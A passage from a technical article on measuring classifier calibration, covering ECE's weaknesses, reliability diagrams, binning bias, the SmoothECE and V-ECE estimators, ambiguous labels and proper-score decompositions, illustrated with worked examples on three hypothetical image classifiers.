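| C | 0.99 on 800 images, 0.54 on 200 | 0.99 and 0.54 | **0** |

ECE shows that A is badly calibrated but does not distinguish B from C, although C's NLL is 26% lower than B's. Any classifier can get an ECE of zero by using its overall accuracy as the confidence on every image, as B does.

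ECE also doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. If A's confidence were 0.81 on every image instead of 0.99, it would be underconfident, but its ECE would still be 0.09. ECE weights the error at each confidence level by how often the classifier uses that level. A classifier that is off by 20 points on a tenth of the images and calibrated on the rest therefore gets 0.02, the same as one that is off by 2 points on all of them. Moskvichev and Sejdinovic argue that this weighting makes ECE a poor tool for comparing models.

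### Reliability diagrams

A reliability diagram plots each bin that ECE averages over as a point, with the bin's mean confidence on the horizontal axis and its accuracy on the vertical axis. A calibrated classifier has its points on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. In our example, A has one point at (0.99, 0.90), well below the diagonal. B has one at (0.90, 0.90), and C has two, at (0.99, 0.99) and (0.54, 0.54). Because the diagram shows how far the predictions spread, it distinguishes B from C, which ECE does not.

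Some reliability diagrams place each point at the centre of its bin instead of at the mean confidence, which can mislead. Silva Filho and colleagues show that this can move a point by up to half the bin's width. In their example, a two-class model gives four cases a probability of 0, of which one is positive, and four cases a probability of 1, of which three are positive. With two bins, the centres are 0.25 and 0.75, which equal the observed frequencies of positives. The model therefore looks perfectly calibrated, although its probabilities differ from those frequencies by 0.25.

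The other choice is leaving out the number of predictions per bin. The 1920 rain forecasts between 40% and 49%, for example, cover only 15 days. It rained on 53% of those days, with a standard error of about 13 points, so chance could easily explain the 8-point gap from the middle of the bin. A histogram of the counts next to the diagram helps, and so do intervals around the points. The simplest intervals treat the number of correct predictions in a bin as binomial. Bröcker and Smith proposed a more realistic method that also resamples the predictions, so that the contents of the bins vary.

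### Top-label, class-wise and full calibration

ECE as defined above uses only the largest predicted probability. Researchers also use "calibrated" for two stronger conditions, each with its own calibration error. Let $p$ be the predicted distribution, $\hat{y}$ the predicted class and $y$ the correct class.

| Notion | Condition | A's error |
|---|---|---|
| Top-label (or confidence) | When the confidence is $c$, the predicted class is right with probability $c$: $P(y=\hat{y} \mid \max_k p_k = c) = c$ | 0.09 |
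| Class-wise | When class $k$ has probability $s$, it is correct with probability $s$: $P(y=k \mid p_k = s) = s$ for every $k$ | 0.018 |
| Full (or canonical) | When the predicted distribution is $q$, the classes occur in the proportions $q$: $P(y=k \mid p = q) = q_k$ for every $k$ | 0.18 |

The three errors for A measure the same overconfidence. A gives its predicted class a probability of 0.99 when the frequency is 0.90, a gap of 0.09. It gives each of the other nine classes 0.0011 when the frequency is 0.0111, a gap of 0.01. The ten gaps sum to 0.18, which is the full calibration error when distance is the sum of absolute differences. Class-wise ECE averages the binned errors of the ten classes, which gives 0.018. On a benchmark with 1,000 classes, the same overconfidence of 0.09 would give a class-wise ECE of 0.00018. B and C have zero error on all three measures.

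Full calibration implies both top-label and class-wise calibration. Neither of these implies the other, though violations in one direction are rare. Silva Filho and colleagues construct a counterexample with 40 inputs and three classes.

| Predicted distribution | Inputs | True classes (1, 2, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 10 | 4, 2, 4 |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 10 | 3, 4, 3 |
| 0.4, 0.6, 0.0 | 10 | 5, 5, 0 |
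| 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 | 10 | 2, 7, 1 |

The classifier gives class 1 a probability of 0.4 on 20 inputs, and class 1 is the true class for 8 of them, or 40%. Every other class and probability in the table matches its observed frequency in the same way, so the classifier is class-wise calibrated. But on the 20 inputs where the highest probability is 0.4, the predicted class is right only 4 + 3 = 7 times, or 35%.

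In papers on image classifiers, "ECE" nearly always means top-label ECE. This is enough for deciding when to hand an image to a person, but not for uses where the other probabilities matter. Pavlovic gives the example of a car whose camera network predicts "no creature" with the same confidence in two cases, but divides the remaining probability differently between "person" and "animal". Top-label ECE does not distinguish these outputs, although the car should perhaps respond to them differently.

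Full calibration is hard to measure with bins because the number of bins grows rapidly with the number of classes. With ten classes, even rounding every probability to the nearest tenth leaves 92,378 possible distributions, but the CIFAR-10 test set has only 10,000 images.

### What a small calibration error guarantees

The true ECE limits how much miscalibration can increase the losses of people who act on predicted probabilities. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, consider a user who acts when the predicted probability of an event exceeds a threshold, with the losses from the two kinds of mistake scaled to sum to one. They prove that the ECE is an upper bound on the difference between this user's expected loss and the lowest expected loss achievable by reinterpreting the same probabilities.

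For A, with the earlier losses of 1 for checking an image and 20 for an uncaught mistake, the guarantee caps the excess loss at 0.09 × 20 = 1.8 per image, or 1,800 over the 1,000 images. Acting on A's stated 0.99 gives a loss of 2,000, while acting on the true value of 0.90 would give 1,000. The excess loss is therefore 1,000, which is within the cap.

B and C both have an ECE of zero, so reinterpreting their confidences cannot help anyone, but they still cost 1,000 and 360. The guarantee applies only to comparisons between a classifier and corrected versions of itself, so it is consistent with the earlier result that ECE does not rank classifiers by usefulness.

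The guarantee holds for the true ECE, which groups only predictions with exactly the same probability, and no one can compute that from a finite test set when the probabilities vary continuously. Rossellini and colleagues adapt an example that shows how much a small change in the forecasts can change the true ECE. An event happens 75% of the time, and a forecaster always gives it 0.75, which is perfectly calibrated. Suppose the forecast is instead 0.749 whenever the event is going to happen and 0.751 whenever it isn't. Each forecast has changed by only 0.001, but the event now always happens when the forecast is 0.749 and never when it is 0.751, so the true ECE jumps from 0 to 0.376. With ordinary bins, both forecasts fall in the same bin and the binned ECE is 0.0005.

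An alternative is the distance from calibration, the average amount the predictions would have to change to match the nearest perfectly calibrated model. In the example it is at most 0.001, and researchers can estimate it reliably from data. But a small distance doesn't protect a user with a threshold of 0.75, who would act exactly when the event isn't going to happen and lose 0.375 per case. A user who interpreted the forecasts perfectly would lose nothing.

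Rossellini and colleagues propose a compromise, the cutoff calibration error. For each interval of probabilities, it sums outcome minus forecast over the cases with forecasts in that interval and divides by the total number of cases. The error is the largest absolute value over all intervals. It can be estimated from data, and twice its value is an upper bound on the extra loss from using the probabilities as given rather than any reinterpretation that keeps their order. Requiring the order to be kept seems reasonable, since few people would carry an umbrella only when the chance of rain is between 20% and 50%.

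Binned ECE approximates the true ECE only if calibration changes little within each bin. This is usually plausible for neural networks, since their overconfidence tends to vary smoothly with confidence, but the test data cannot prove it.

### Why finite data push the estimate up

Even when the bins are suitable, chance makes the measured ECE too high on average. Take a bin with $n$ predictions, all with confidence $p$, from a perfectly calibrated classifier. The number of correct predictions is binomial, so the accuracy in the bin has mean $p$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. It will almost never equal $p$ exactly. ECE takes the absolute value of the difference, so a bin that comes out too high and a bin that comes out too low both add to the total. A normal variable with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$ has an average absolute value of $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$, so the average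 gap is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{\pi n}}.$$

The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, so 15 bins with equal numbers of images hold about 667 each. If every confidence is near 0.95, the formula gives 0.0067, so a perfectly calibrated classifier would have a measured ECE of about 0.007. The table shows how this value changes with the set-up.

| Test images | Equal-sized bins | Confidence | Average ECE of a perfectly calibrated classifier |
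|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 15 | 0.95 | 0.0067 |
| 10,000 | 15 | 0.99 | 0.0031 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.95 | 0.0174 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.0017 |
| 1,000 | 15 | 0.95 | 0.0213 |

The floor grows with the square root of the number of bins and shrinks with the square root of the number of images. Small ECE values from test sets of different sizes are therefore not comparable.

The floor on CIFAR-10 is lower than 0.007 in practice, because most confidences are close to 1, where the outcomes vary less. Suppose a calibrated classifier has a confidence of 0.999 in twelve of fifteen equal-mass bins, 0.95 in two, and 0.65 in the last. Its accuracy is 96.9%, and its floor is about 0.003. Equal-width bins would lower the floor further, since one bin would hold nearly all the images. Published ECEs for good CIFAR-10 classifiers are often near 0.01, and most of such a value is probably real miscalibration.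 A difference of 0.002 between two classifiers, however, is weak evidence that one is better calibrated.

The zeros for B and C come from test results that match their confidences exactly. On fresh sets of 1,000 images from the same source, both would have an average ECE of about 0.008. A's would stay close to 0.09, because its accuracy would almost always fall on the same side of its confidence, so taking the absolute value would add almost no bias. The upward bias is thus worst for the best-calibrated models, which researchers most want to compare. Averaging over seeds reduces the scatter but not the bias.

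No formula removes the bias entirely. In *V-ECE*, Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) use a classical argument to show this for the simplest case, a model that always predicts 0.5 for a yes-or-no event. If the event's true frequency is $\theta$, the true calibration error is $|\theta - 0.5|$. The expected value of any estimator computed from $n$ outcomes is a polynomial in $\theta$. Polynomials have no corners, but $|\theta - 0.5|$ has one at 0.5, so every estimator is biased for some $\theta$, however large the test set.

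### Equal-mass bins and debiasing

With equal-width bins, an accurate network's confidences fall mostly into the top bin and leave the others almost empty. Equal-mass bins, also called equal-frequency bins, hold the same number of images each, so no bin's accuracy depends on a handful of cases. Pavlovic reports that Roelofs and colleagues found them less biased than equal-width bins and urged researchers to switch. They also proposed using as many bins as possible while accuracy still rises from each bin to the next, which assumes that a classifier's more confident predictions are right more often.

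Equal-mass bins still assume that calibration is roughly constant within a bin, and this assumption is weakest at low confidence. On CIFAR-10, the lowest of 15 bins holds the 667 least confident images, so it might cover confidences from 0.3 to 0.9, and overconfidence in one part of that range offsets underconfidence in another. Pavlovic also cites work that found these adaptive versions so sensitive to the number of bins that they ranked models inconsistently.

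Another remedy is to subtract the expected noise. This works cleanly only for the squared version of the error. If bin $b$ has $n_b$ images and accuracy $a_b$, and $g_b$ is the gap between its accuracy and its mean confidence, the debiased estimate of Kumar and colleagues is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_b n_b\left(g_b^2 - \frac{a_b(1-a_b)}{n_b - 1}\right).$$

The subtracted term estimates the variance of the accuracy in the bin. Suppose B gets 910 of 1,000 new images right. The squared gap is 0.0001 and the correction is 0.000082, which leaves 0.000018, so most of the apparent error disappears. If B gets 905 right, the result is slightly negative, which indicates no miscalibration in the data. The method corrects for sampling noise, but it still depends on the choice of bins and misses errors that offset each other within a bin. The result is also a squared error, which readers may find harder to interpret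 than a gap. For example, a squared error of 0.0001 corresponds to a gap of 0.01.

### SmoothECE

Błasiok and Nakkiran's SmoothECE replaces the bins with smoothing. Each prediction has a residual, which is 1 minus the confidence if the prediction is right and 0 minus the confidence if it is wrong. SmoothECE places each residual at its confidence on the line from 0 to 1 and spreads it out with a bell-shaped curve. It then adds the curves and integrates the absolute value of the sum. Residuals with similar confidences and opposite signs offset each other, as they do in a bin, but a small change in confidence cannot move a prediction into a different bin.

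The curve's smoothing width plays the role of the bin width. The method automatically chooses the width that equals the resulting error. The curve is therefore finer for better-calibrated models, which keeps small errors visible.

Using SmoothECE assumes that only errors that persist over a range of confidences matter. The forecasts of 0.749 and 0.751 have residuals of opposite sign, and because the forecasts are so close, the residuals largely cancel. SmoothECE is therefore about 0.017, while the true ECE is 0.376. SmoothECE is closely related to the distance from calibration and, like that distance, is stable but a weak guide to decisions. A paper that reports it should not present it as an estimate of ordinary ECE.

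### V-ECE

Berta and colleagues take a different approach. ECE, they show, equals the largest amount by which recalibration could lower a suitable proper loss. Anyone who fits a particular recalibration and measures how much it helps on new data therefore gets, on average, at most the true ECE. V-ECE does this on the test set itself, in four steps:

1. Divide the test predictions into five parts.
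2. On four parts, fit a recalibrator, a small model that predicts the outcome from the classifier's probability.
3. For each prediction in the remaining part, compare the recalibrated probability with the original. If the recalibrated one is lower, record the original probability minus the outcome (1 or 0). If it is higher, record the outcome minus the original probability.
4. Repeat for each part and average the recorded values. If the average is negative, report zero.

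For A, the recalibrator lowers 0.99 to about 0.90, so every image is on the "lower" side. A correct prediction adds −0.01 and a mistake adds 0.99, so the average is 0.9 × (−0.01) + 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.09. For B, the recalibrated value lands slightly above or below 0.90 by chance. Either way, the values average about zero, because we compute them on outcomes that were not used to choose the side.

The estimate depends only on which side of the model's confidence the recalibrator places the true accuracy. If the recalibrator puts A's true accuracy at 0.80 instead of 0.90, the estimate is still 0.09, but if it gets the side wrong, the estimate falls. The lower bound requires only that the test images are independent draws from the same source. It holds for the estimate averaged over many test sets, before negative values are rounded up to zero, so a single estimate can exceed the true calibration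 error by chance. The recalibrator determines how close the bound comes to the true calibration error. Berta and colleagues use temperature scaling followed by a small set of decision trees that correct the remaining miscalibration, which takes about two seconds per 1,000 predictions on a laptop.

Testing an ECE estimator requires classifiers whose true ECE is known. Berta and colleagues started from the predictions of eight kinds of model on 22 two-class and 21 multi-class tabular datasets. They fitted a separate model to the real outcomes, treated its output as the true frequencies, and drew new labels from it. The paper's appendix gives these results for the 176 two-class models:

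| Estimator | Median estimate as a multiple of the true ECE | Estimates above the true ECE | Total error as a share of total true ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 equal-width bins | 1.33 | 88% | 34% |
| 15 equal-mass bins | 1.21 | 75% | 28% |
| SmoothECE | 1.43 | 87% | 37% |
| V-ECE | 0.84 | 27% | 22% |

V-ECE errs in the opposite direction from the other estimators, and by less. Some figures in the paper's main text differ from these, and in those figures V-ECE is statistically tied with equal-mass bins. The comparison also disadvantages SmoothECE, which is designed to estimate a different quantity. A version of V-ECE with a simple three-parameter recalibrator did as well as the standard version, as expected if all that matters is whether the recalibrated probability is above or below the original prediction.

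V-ECE estimates the full calibration error of models with three or more classes, for which binning is impractical. Its median estimate was about 70% of the true value, and it was the most accurate of five estimators. An existing kernel-smoothing method typically gave more than twice the true value. V-ECE was much less accurate for squared errors, which require the recalibrated probability itself to be right, and its estimates were less than half of the true value.

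A good estimate of each model's ECE does not guarantee a good ranking of models. When Berta and colleagues ranked the eight two-class models on each dataset, SmoothECE agreed better with the true order than V-ECE did. The rank correlations were 0.73 for SmoothECE and 0.62 for V-ECE in the paper's text, but 0.78 and 0.66 in its table. An upward bias that all the models share does not change their order. For multi-class models, V-ECE gave the best ranking.

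The benchmark contains no image classifiers, its true frequencies come from another fitted model, and many of the two-class models were already nearly calibrated. For CIFAR-10, V-ECE is therefore best used as a check on binned ECE. If binned ECE is 0.01 and V-ECE is near zero, much of the 0.01 may be noise.

V-ECE can also split the two-class error into overconfident and underconfident parts that add up to the total. This works for top-label calibration too, because a prediction is either right or wrong. For A, the overconfident part would be 0.09 and the underconfident part zero, so the split shows the direction of the error, which ECE does not.

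### When people disagree about the label

All these estimators treat the given label as correct. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, study calibration when people disagree about an image's label. Suppose 70% of people see a cat in a small, blurry image and 30% see a dog, so the majority label is "cat". A classifier that gives "cat" a probability of 1 on every such image is perfectly calibrated against the majority labels. If each label instead comes from a randomly chosen person, the classifier is right only 70% of the time, and its calibration error is 0.30.

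One experiment used synthetic data with three groups of points, one of which had labels split 70 to 30. A network was trained on majority labels and then corrected with temperature scaling, also fitted to majority labels. The correction lowered the ECE against majority labels from 3.25% to 1.11% but raised the ECE against labels drawn from the split from 6.26% to 9.64%. Both changes occurred because temperature scaling had increased the network's confidence.

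They then used CIFAR-10H, which has about 51 human labels for each image in the CIFAR-10 test set. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 and a Vision Transformer, which reached accuracies of 97.3% and 98.1%. They fitted the corrections on 5,000 test images and evaluated them on the other 5,000. To measure ECE against human judgement, they drew one label per image from the human votes, computed ECE with 15 equal-width bins, and averaged the results over 100 draws.

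| Network | Correction | Fitted temperature | ECE against human votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None | | 4.97% |
| ResNet-50 | Temperature fitted to majority labels | 2.03 | 4.29% |
| ResNet-50 | Temperature fitted to human votes | 3.18 | 1.51% |
| Vision Transformer | None | | 4.99% |
| Vision Transformer | Temperature fitted to majority labels | 2.04 | 4.48% |
| Vision Transformer | Temperature fitted to human votes | 3.07 | 0.85% |

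Matching the spread of human votes took a higher temperature than matching the majority vote, which made the predictions much less confident. After the usual correction, the remaining error was about 2 points on images where the voters nearly all agreed and about 18 points where they disagreed most. One randomly chosen vote per image was enough to fit the better temperature, giving an ECE of 1.45% for the ResNet-50 and 0.81% for the Vision Transformer.

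For the ResNet-50, changing the target of the correction from majority labels to human votes lowered the ECE by about two thirds. Of the proper scores, the NLL against the votes fell from 0.363 to 0.293, but the Brier score fell only from 0.112 to 0.110.

The differences between the targets are far too large to be sampling noise, though the values below 1% are close to the range where noise matters. Tao and colleagues do not report the ECE of the CIFAR-10H networks against majority labels, so the direct evidence that improving ECE against one target can worsen it against the other comes from the invented data. On CIFAR-10H, the usual correction slightly improved the match with human votes but left most of the error.

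The right target depends on the question. Tao and colleagues call the label drawn from the votes the "true label" because they regard disagreement as uncertainty that belongs to the task. This suits tasks where experts reasonably differ, such as judging whether one sentence implies another. On a set of such sentence pairs with 100 human labels each, a language model had an ECE of 10.55% against the votes after the usual correction, and 3.22% after fitting to the votes.

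The argument is weaker for CIFAR-10. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat even if the 32-by-32 version confuses people, and the votes measure how hard the image is for people to identify. A classifier that identifies the animal better than the voters should be more confident than they are, but calibration against the votes would count the extra confidence as error. A user who will compare the classifier's confidence with the judgement of one human checker still needs calibration against the votes, because the checker decides whether the prediction was right.

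## How proper scores split into calibration and discrimination

NLL and the Brier score combine calibration with discrimination by an exact rule that holds for every proper score:

$$\text{average score} = \text{miscalibration} - \text{discrimination} + \text{uncertainty}.$$

Miscalibration is the penalty for probabilities that do not match the observed frequencies. Discrimination is the credit for separating inputs with different outcomes. Uncertainty depends only on how common each class is in the test set, so it is the same for every classifier tested on that set. Murphy split the Brier score into these three terms in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973). Bröcker proved in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) that the same split works for any strictly proper score and any finite number of classes. Weather researchers call miscalibration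 "reliability" and discrimination "resolution", so lower reliability is better in their papers.

### A derivation from three forecasts

The shortest derivation is in Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*. The rain forecaster said "60%" on 50 days, 45 of them wet, and "40%" on 150 days, 15 of them wet. A recalibrated version replaces each forecast with the observed frequency, so 60% becomes 90% and 40% becomes 10%. A base-rate version uses 30% every day, because 60 of the 200 days were wet. The table gives the Brier scores, counting only the probability of rain.

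| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| As issued | 0.18 |
| Recalibrated | 0.09 |
| Base rate | 0.21 |

Miscalibration is how much recalibration lowers the score, 0.18 − 0.09 = 0.09. Discrimination is how much lower the recalibrated forecast scores than the base rate, 0.21 − 0.09 = 0.12. Uncertainty is the base rate's score, 0.21. Miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty equals the original score, 0.09 − 0.12 + 0.21 = 0.18. This always holds because the recalibrated and base-rate scores cancel out.

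Murphy's formulas, which average squared distances, give the same numbers. The issued forecasts are 0.3 away from the observed frequencies every day, which gives $0.3^2 = 0.09$. The observed frequencies are 0.6 away from the base rate on a quarter of the days and 0.2 away on the rest, which gives $0.25 \times 0.6^2 + 0.75 \times 0.2^2 = 0.12$.

### The general identity

Let $s(p, q)$ be the expected score of a forecaster who reports $p$ when the classes occur with frequencies $q$. The entropy $e(q) = s(q,q)$ is the expected score for reporting $q$, and the divergence $d(p,q) = s(p,q) - s(q,q)$ is the extra penalty for reporting $p$ instead. The divergence is never negative when the score is proper.

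Let $c$ be the class frequencies among all inputs that receive the same predicted distribution $p$, and let $b$ be the class frequencies in the whole test set. The average score of the inputs that share a prediction is

$$s(p,c) = d(p,c) + e(c).$$

Someone who reported $b$ for these inputs would score $s(b,c) = d(b,c) + e(c)$. The penalties for reporting $b$ are fixed numbers, one per class, and $c$ only sets their weights. Averaging over the whole test set therefore replaces $c$ with its average, which is $b$, and the result is $s(b,b) = e(b)$. Hence $\mathbb{E}[e(c)] = e(b) - \mathbb{E}[d(b,c)]$, and

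$$\mathbb{E}[\text{score}] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[d(p,c)]}_{\text{miscalibration}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[d(b,c)]}_{\text{discrimination}} + \underbrace{e(b)}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

Many papers split the score into only two terms, miscalibration and $\mathbb{E}[e(c)]$, which they call refinement. Refinement is uncertainty minus discrimination, so lower is better.

| Score | Divergence $d(p,q)$ | Entropy $e(q)$ |
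|---|---|---|
| NLL | $\sum_k q_k \ln(q_k/p_k)$ | $-\sum_k q_k \ln q_k$ |
| Brier | $\sum_k (p_k - q_k)^2$ | $1 - \sum_k q_k^2$ |

For the Brier score, miscalibration is the average squared distance between the predicted distributions $p$ and the observed class frequencies $c$. For NLL, it is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average extra logarithmic penalty for using $p$ when the classes occur with frequencies $c$. *Kullback–Leibler Divergence as a Forecast Skill Score with Classic Reliability–Resolution–Uncertainty Decomposition* recommends this form to weather forecasters because they already know the Brier version. Both terms measure full calibration because $c$ is conditioned on the whole predicted distribution.

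### The components of A, B and C

Suppose the ten classes are equally common among the images and among each classifier's predictions. The Brier uncertainty is then $1 - 10 \times 0.1^2 = 0.9$, and the NLL uncertainty is $\ln 10 = 2.303$.

| Classifier | Score | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Brier | 0.009 | 0.711 | 0.900 | **0.198** |
| B | Brier | 0 | 0.711 | 0.900 | **0.189** |
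| C | Brier | 0 | 0.747 | 0.900 | **0.153** |
| A | NLL | 0.144 | 1.758 | 2.303 | **0.689** |
| B | NLL | 0 | 1.758 | 2.303 | **0.545** |
| C | NLL | 0 | 1.900 | 2.303 | **0.403** |

A's Brier miscalibration is the sum of its squared gaps, $0.09^2 + 9 \times 0.01^2 = 0.009$. Its NLL miscalibration is $0.9 \ln(0.90/0.99) + 0.1 \ln(0.0111/0.0011) = 0.144$, which is exactly how much A's NLL exceeds B's. A and B have the same discrimination because it depends only on the observed frequencies, which are 90% for the predicted class in both cases.

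For NLL, discrimination is the information that the predictions carry about the labels. It is 2.54 bits for A and B and 2.74 bits for C, while knowing the label exactly would give 3.32 bits.

C beats B whichever strictly proper score is used. Keeping C's predicted classes and always reporting 0.90 gives B's predictions, but C's predictions cannot be recovered from B's. Bröcker calls C "sufficient" for B in such a case, and proves that the sufficient forecast discriminates at least as well under every strictly proper score. Both classifiers are calibrated, so C's total score is also better. When neither forecast can be derived from the other, or when one is miscalibrated, the ranking can depend on the score.

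### Equal totals and opposite changes

Two classifiers can have the same total score for different reasons. If C had a confidence of 0.94 instead of 0.54 on its harder images but got the same 108 right, its discrimination would stay at 0.747 and its miscalibration would rise to 0.036. Its Brier score would be 0.188, practically the same as B's 0.189. Recalibration would bring this version of C back to 0.153, but it could not improve B's score.

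Calibration can also get worse while discrimination improves. Suppose two forecasters predict an event that happens half the time. Each says either "90%" or "10%", each is calibrated, and their errors are independent. When both say "90%", the event happens 98.8% of the time, so their average forecast of 90% is underconfident. Averaging raises the miscalibration from 0 to 0.006, but it also raises the discrimination from 0.160 to 0.195, and the Brier score improves from 0.090 to 0.061. Someone who looked only at calibration would conclude that averaging made the forecasts worse. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, point out that an average of calibrated classifiers is generally not calibrated.

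Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and estimated the calibration and refinement parts of the NLL on held-out images after each epoch, or pass through the training data. The two errors reached their minimums at different epochs, so the epoch with the lowest total NLL was best for neither. Their explanation is that the network can keep getting better at telling the classes apart while the overconfidence that Guo and colleagues described grows. This would account for the CIFAR-100 run in which the test error fell while the NLL rose.

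They also show how miscalibration and refinement can change separately in a model simple enough to solve. Two classes form bell-shaped clouds of points, and the classifier computes its probability from a weighted sum of the input's coordinates. The direction of the weight vector determines the refinement, regardless of the vector's length. The length determines how extreme the probabilities are, and for each reasonable direction exactly one length gives zero miscalibration. Training may not reach the best direction and the right length at the same time.

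### Why ECE can disagree with NLL

ECE also averages the gaps between predictions and frequencies, but it is not the miscalibration term of NLL or the Brier score. Chidambaram and Ge prove that if we raise the gaps to a whole-number power and average them, only the square gives the miscalibration term of a proper score, so the absolute gap that ECE uses does not. Berta and colleagues explain in the V-ECE paper that the absolute gap has a corner where the frequency equals the prediction, and a single score would need such a corner at every possible prediction. Their estimator avoids this problem by using a different proper score for each prediction.

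The table shows how much the three measures can differ. Each row is a ten-class classifier that has the same confidence on every image and spreads the remaining probability evenly over the other nine classes, as in the running example. The first row is classifier A.

| Accuracy | Confidence | ECE | Brier miscalibration | NLL miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.009 | 0.144 |
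| 90% | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.009 | 0.031 |
| 50% | 0.59 | 0.09 | 0.009 | 0.016 |

When confidence exceeds accuracy by nine points, the gap adds about nine times as much NLL at a confidence of 0.99 as at 0.59, because NLL depends on ratios of probabilities. At 0.99, the predicted error rate is 1% and the actual rate is 10%, ten times higher.

NLL can rank two classifiers in the opposite order from ECE and the Brier score. Suppose two classifiers are both 98% accurate, and one always has a confidence of 0.9999 while the other always has 0.94. The first has the lower ECE, 0.02 against 0.04, and the lower Brier score. But its NLL miscalibration is 0.086 against 0.019, and since the two discriminate equally well, its NLL is worse by 0.067. The Brier score can also disagree with ECE, because squaring gives more weight to large gaps between confidence and accuracy. A 20-point gap on a tenth of the images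 adds ten times as much to the Brier score as a 2-point gap on all of them, although ECE is 0.02 in both cases.

ECE also covers only the top label. Chidambaram and Ge prove that, for NLL and the Brier score, the top-label version of the miscalibration term is never larger than the full version. For A, the top-label Brier term is 0.0081 and the full term is 0.009. A paper can therefore report the top-label term next to the full score, as a lower bound on the full miscalibration term. Computing the whole score from the top label alone is a mistake, which they found in published work on language models. A ten-class classifier that always gives a wrong class a confidence of 0.11 has a top-label squared error of only 0.012, because its confidence in that class is low. Its full Brier score is 0.90, no better than uniform guessing.

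### Miscalibration as the loss that recalibration would remove

The rain example defined miscalibration as the saving from replacing each forecast with the observed frequency. Berta and colleagues, in the 2025 paper, prove that no other replacement saves more. If $f$ is the classifier and $g$ is any function that turns one predicted distribution into another, then

$$\text{miscalibration} = \text{score}(f) - \min_g \text{score}(g \circ f).$$

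Among inputs with prediction $p$, reporting $g(p)$ gives an average score of $d(g(p), c) + e(c)$, which is lowest when $g(p) = c$ because the divergence $d$ is then zero. This $g$ is best for every strictly proper score, although how much it lowers the score differs. For A, it replaces 0.99 with 0.90, which turns A into B and lowers the NLL by 0.144. Refinement is the loss that remains after applying this $g$.

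Because $g$ receives only the prediction, recalibration could not help the forecaster who says "30%" every day. Zhu and Ebert state the general rule for weather forecasts, that statistical correction can repair reliability but cannot improve resolution. Recalibration leaves discrimination unchanged if it keeps different predictions different, but merging them discards information and can make discrimination worse. Replacing C's two confidences with their average, 0.90, turns C into B and worsens the Brier score by 0.036.

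The identity lets us estimate miscalibration without bins, even with many classes, using the same held-out recalibration as V-ECE. The recalibration function has to come from a limited family, because an unrestricted search would memorise the labels. Temperature scaling is the usual choice for neural networks. As with V-ECE, the estimate is too low on average, here by exactly $\mathbb{E}[d(\hat g(p), c)]$, where $\hat g$ is the fitted function.

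### Grouping loss

A calibrated classifier can still give wrong probabilities for individual inputs. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives the example of a calibrated model that assigns a 0.6 probability of cancer to a group of people, 60% of whom have it. Half of the group could belong to a subgroup in which everyone has cancer, and half to one in which only 20% do, so 0.6 would be wrong for every one of them.

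Let $q$ be the true class probabilities given everything in the input. Refinement then splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{score}] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[d(p,c)]}_{\text{miscalibration}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[d(c,q)]}_{\text{grouping loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[e(q)]}_{\text{irreducible loss}}.$$

Grouping loss is the extra loss from giving the same prediction to inputs with different true probabilities. For the Brier score, it is the variance of the true probabilities among inputs with the same prediction, which is $0.4^2 = 0.16$ in the cancer example. No calibration measure detects it, because they all compare $p$ with $c$ and don't use $q$.

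C could have this problem too. Suppose the predicted class has a true probability of 0.90 on 100 of its 200 harder images and 0.18 on the other 100. C would still get 108 right, would still be calibrated, and could not raise its accuracy by changing its answers. But a classifier that distinguished the two groups would have a Brier score of 0.124 instead of 0.153.

Nobody knows $q$ for real images, so Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound on how much it varies among images with the same confidence. They group images into bins of similar confidence and use a decision tree to divide each bin into regions, based on the network's last internal layer. If the network is right on 60% of the images with a confidence of 0.7 in one region and 80% in another, $q$ varies at least that much among those images. They choose the regions on one half of the data and measure accuracy on the other.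 They then subtract the variation that chance alone would produce and the variation caused by mixing different confidences in a bin.

They applied the method to 15 networks pre-trained on ImageNet. On ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of ImageNet classes, most networks had substantial grouping loss, and recalibration did not remove it. After recalibration, ConvNeXt was calibrated overall but strongly overconfident in one region and underconfident in another. A Vision Transformer with slightly better accuracy had less grouping loss. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the method found little or no grouping loss. A language model that sorted questions by topic had grouping loss on topics it had not trained on, but the method found no evidence of it on familiar topics. A lower bound near zero does not prove that grouping loss is absent, since the tree may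 have missed the relevant regions. The results are still good evidence that calibration on familiar data is a poor guide to individual predictions under distribution shift. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) applied the same bound to the confidence scores of language models.

### Loss at each level of information

Charpentier and Fernandes Machado place all these splits in one scheme. A classifier compresses an image into a predicted distribution, and the image is itself a partial record of a scene. Each step loses information about the label. If $q_1$ holds the true class probabilities given some information, and $q_2$ those given more, then any prediction $p$ based on the smaller amount satisfies

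$$\mathbb{E}[\text{score}] = \mathbb{E}[d(p,q_1)] + \mathbb{E}[d(q_1,q_2)] + \mathbb{E}[e(q_2)].$$

If the smaller amount is the prediction and the larger is the image, this is the grouping-loss formula. For NLL, the middle term is the information about the label that is in the image but not in the prediction. Repeating the step from the image to the scene gives four terms.

| Term | What can reduce it |
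|---|---|
| Miscalibration | Recalibration |
| Grouping loss | A better classifier of the same images |
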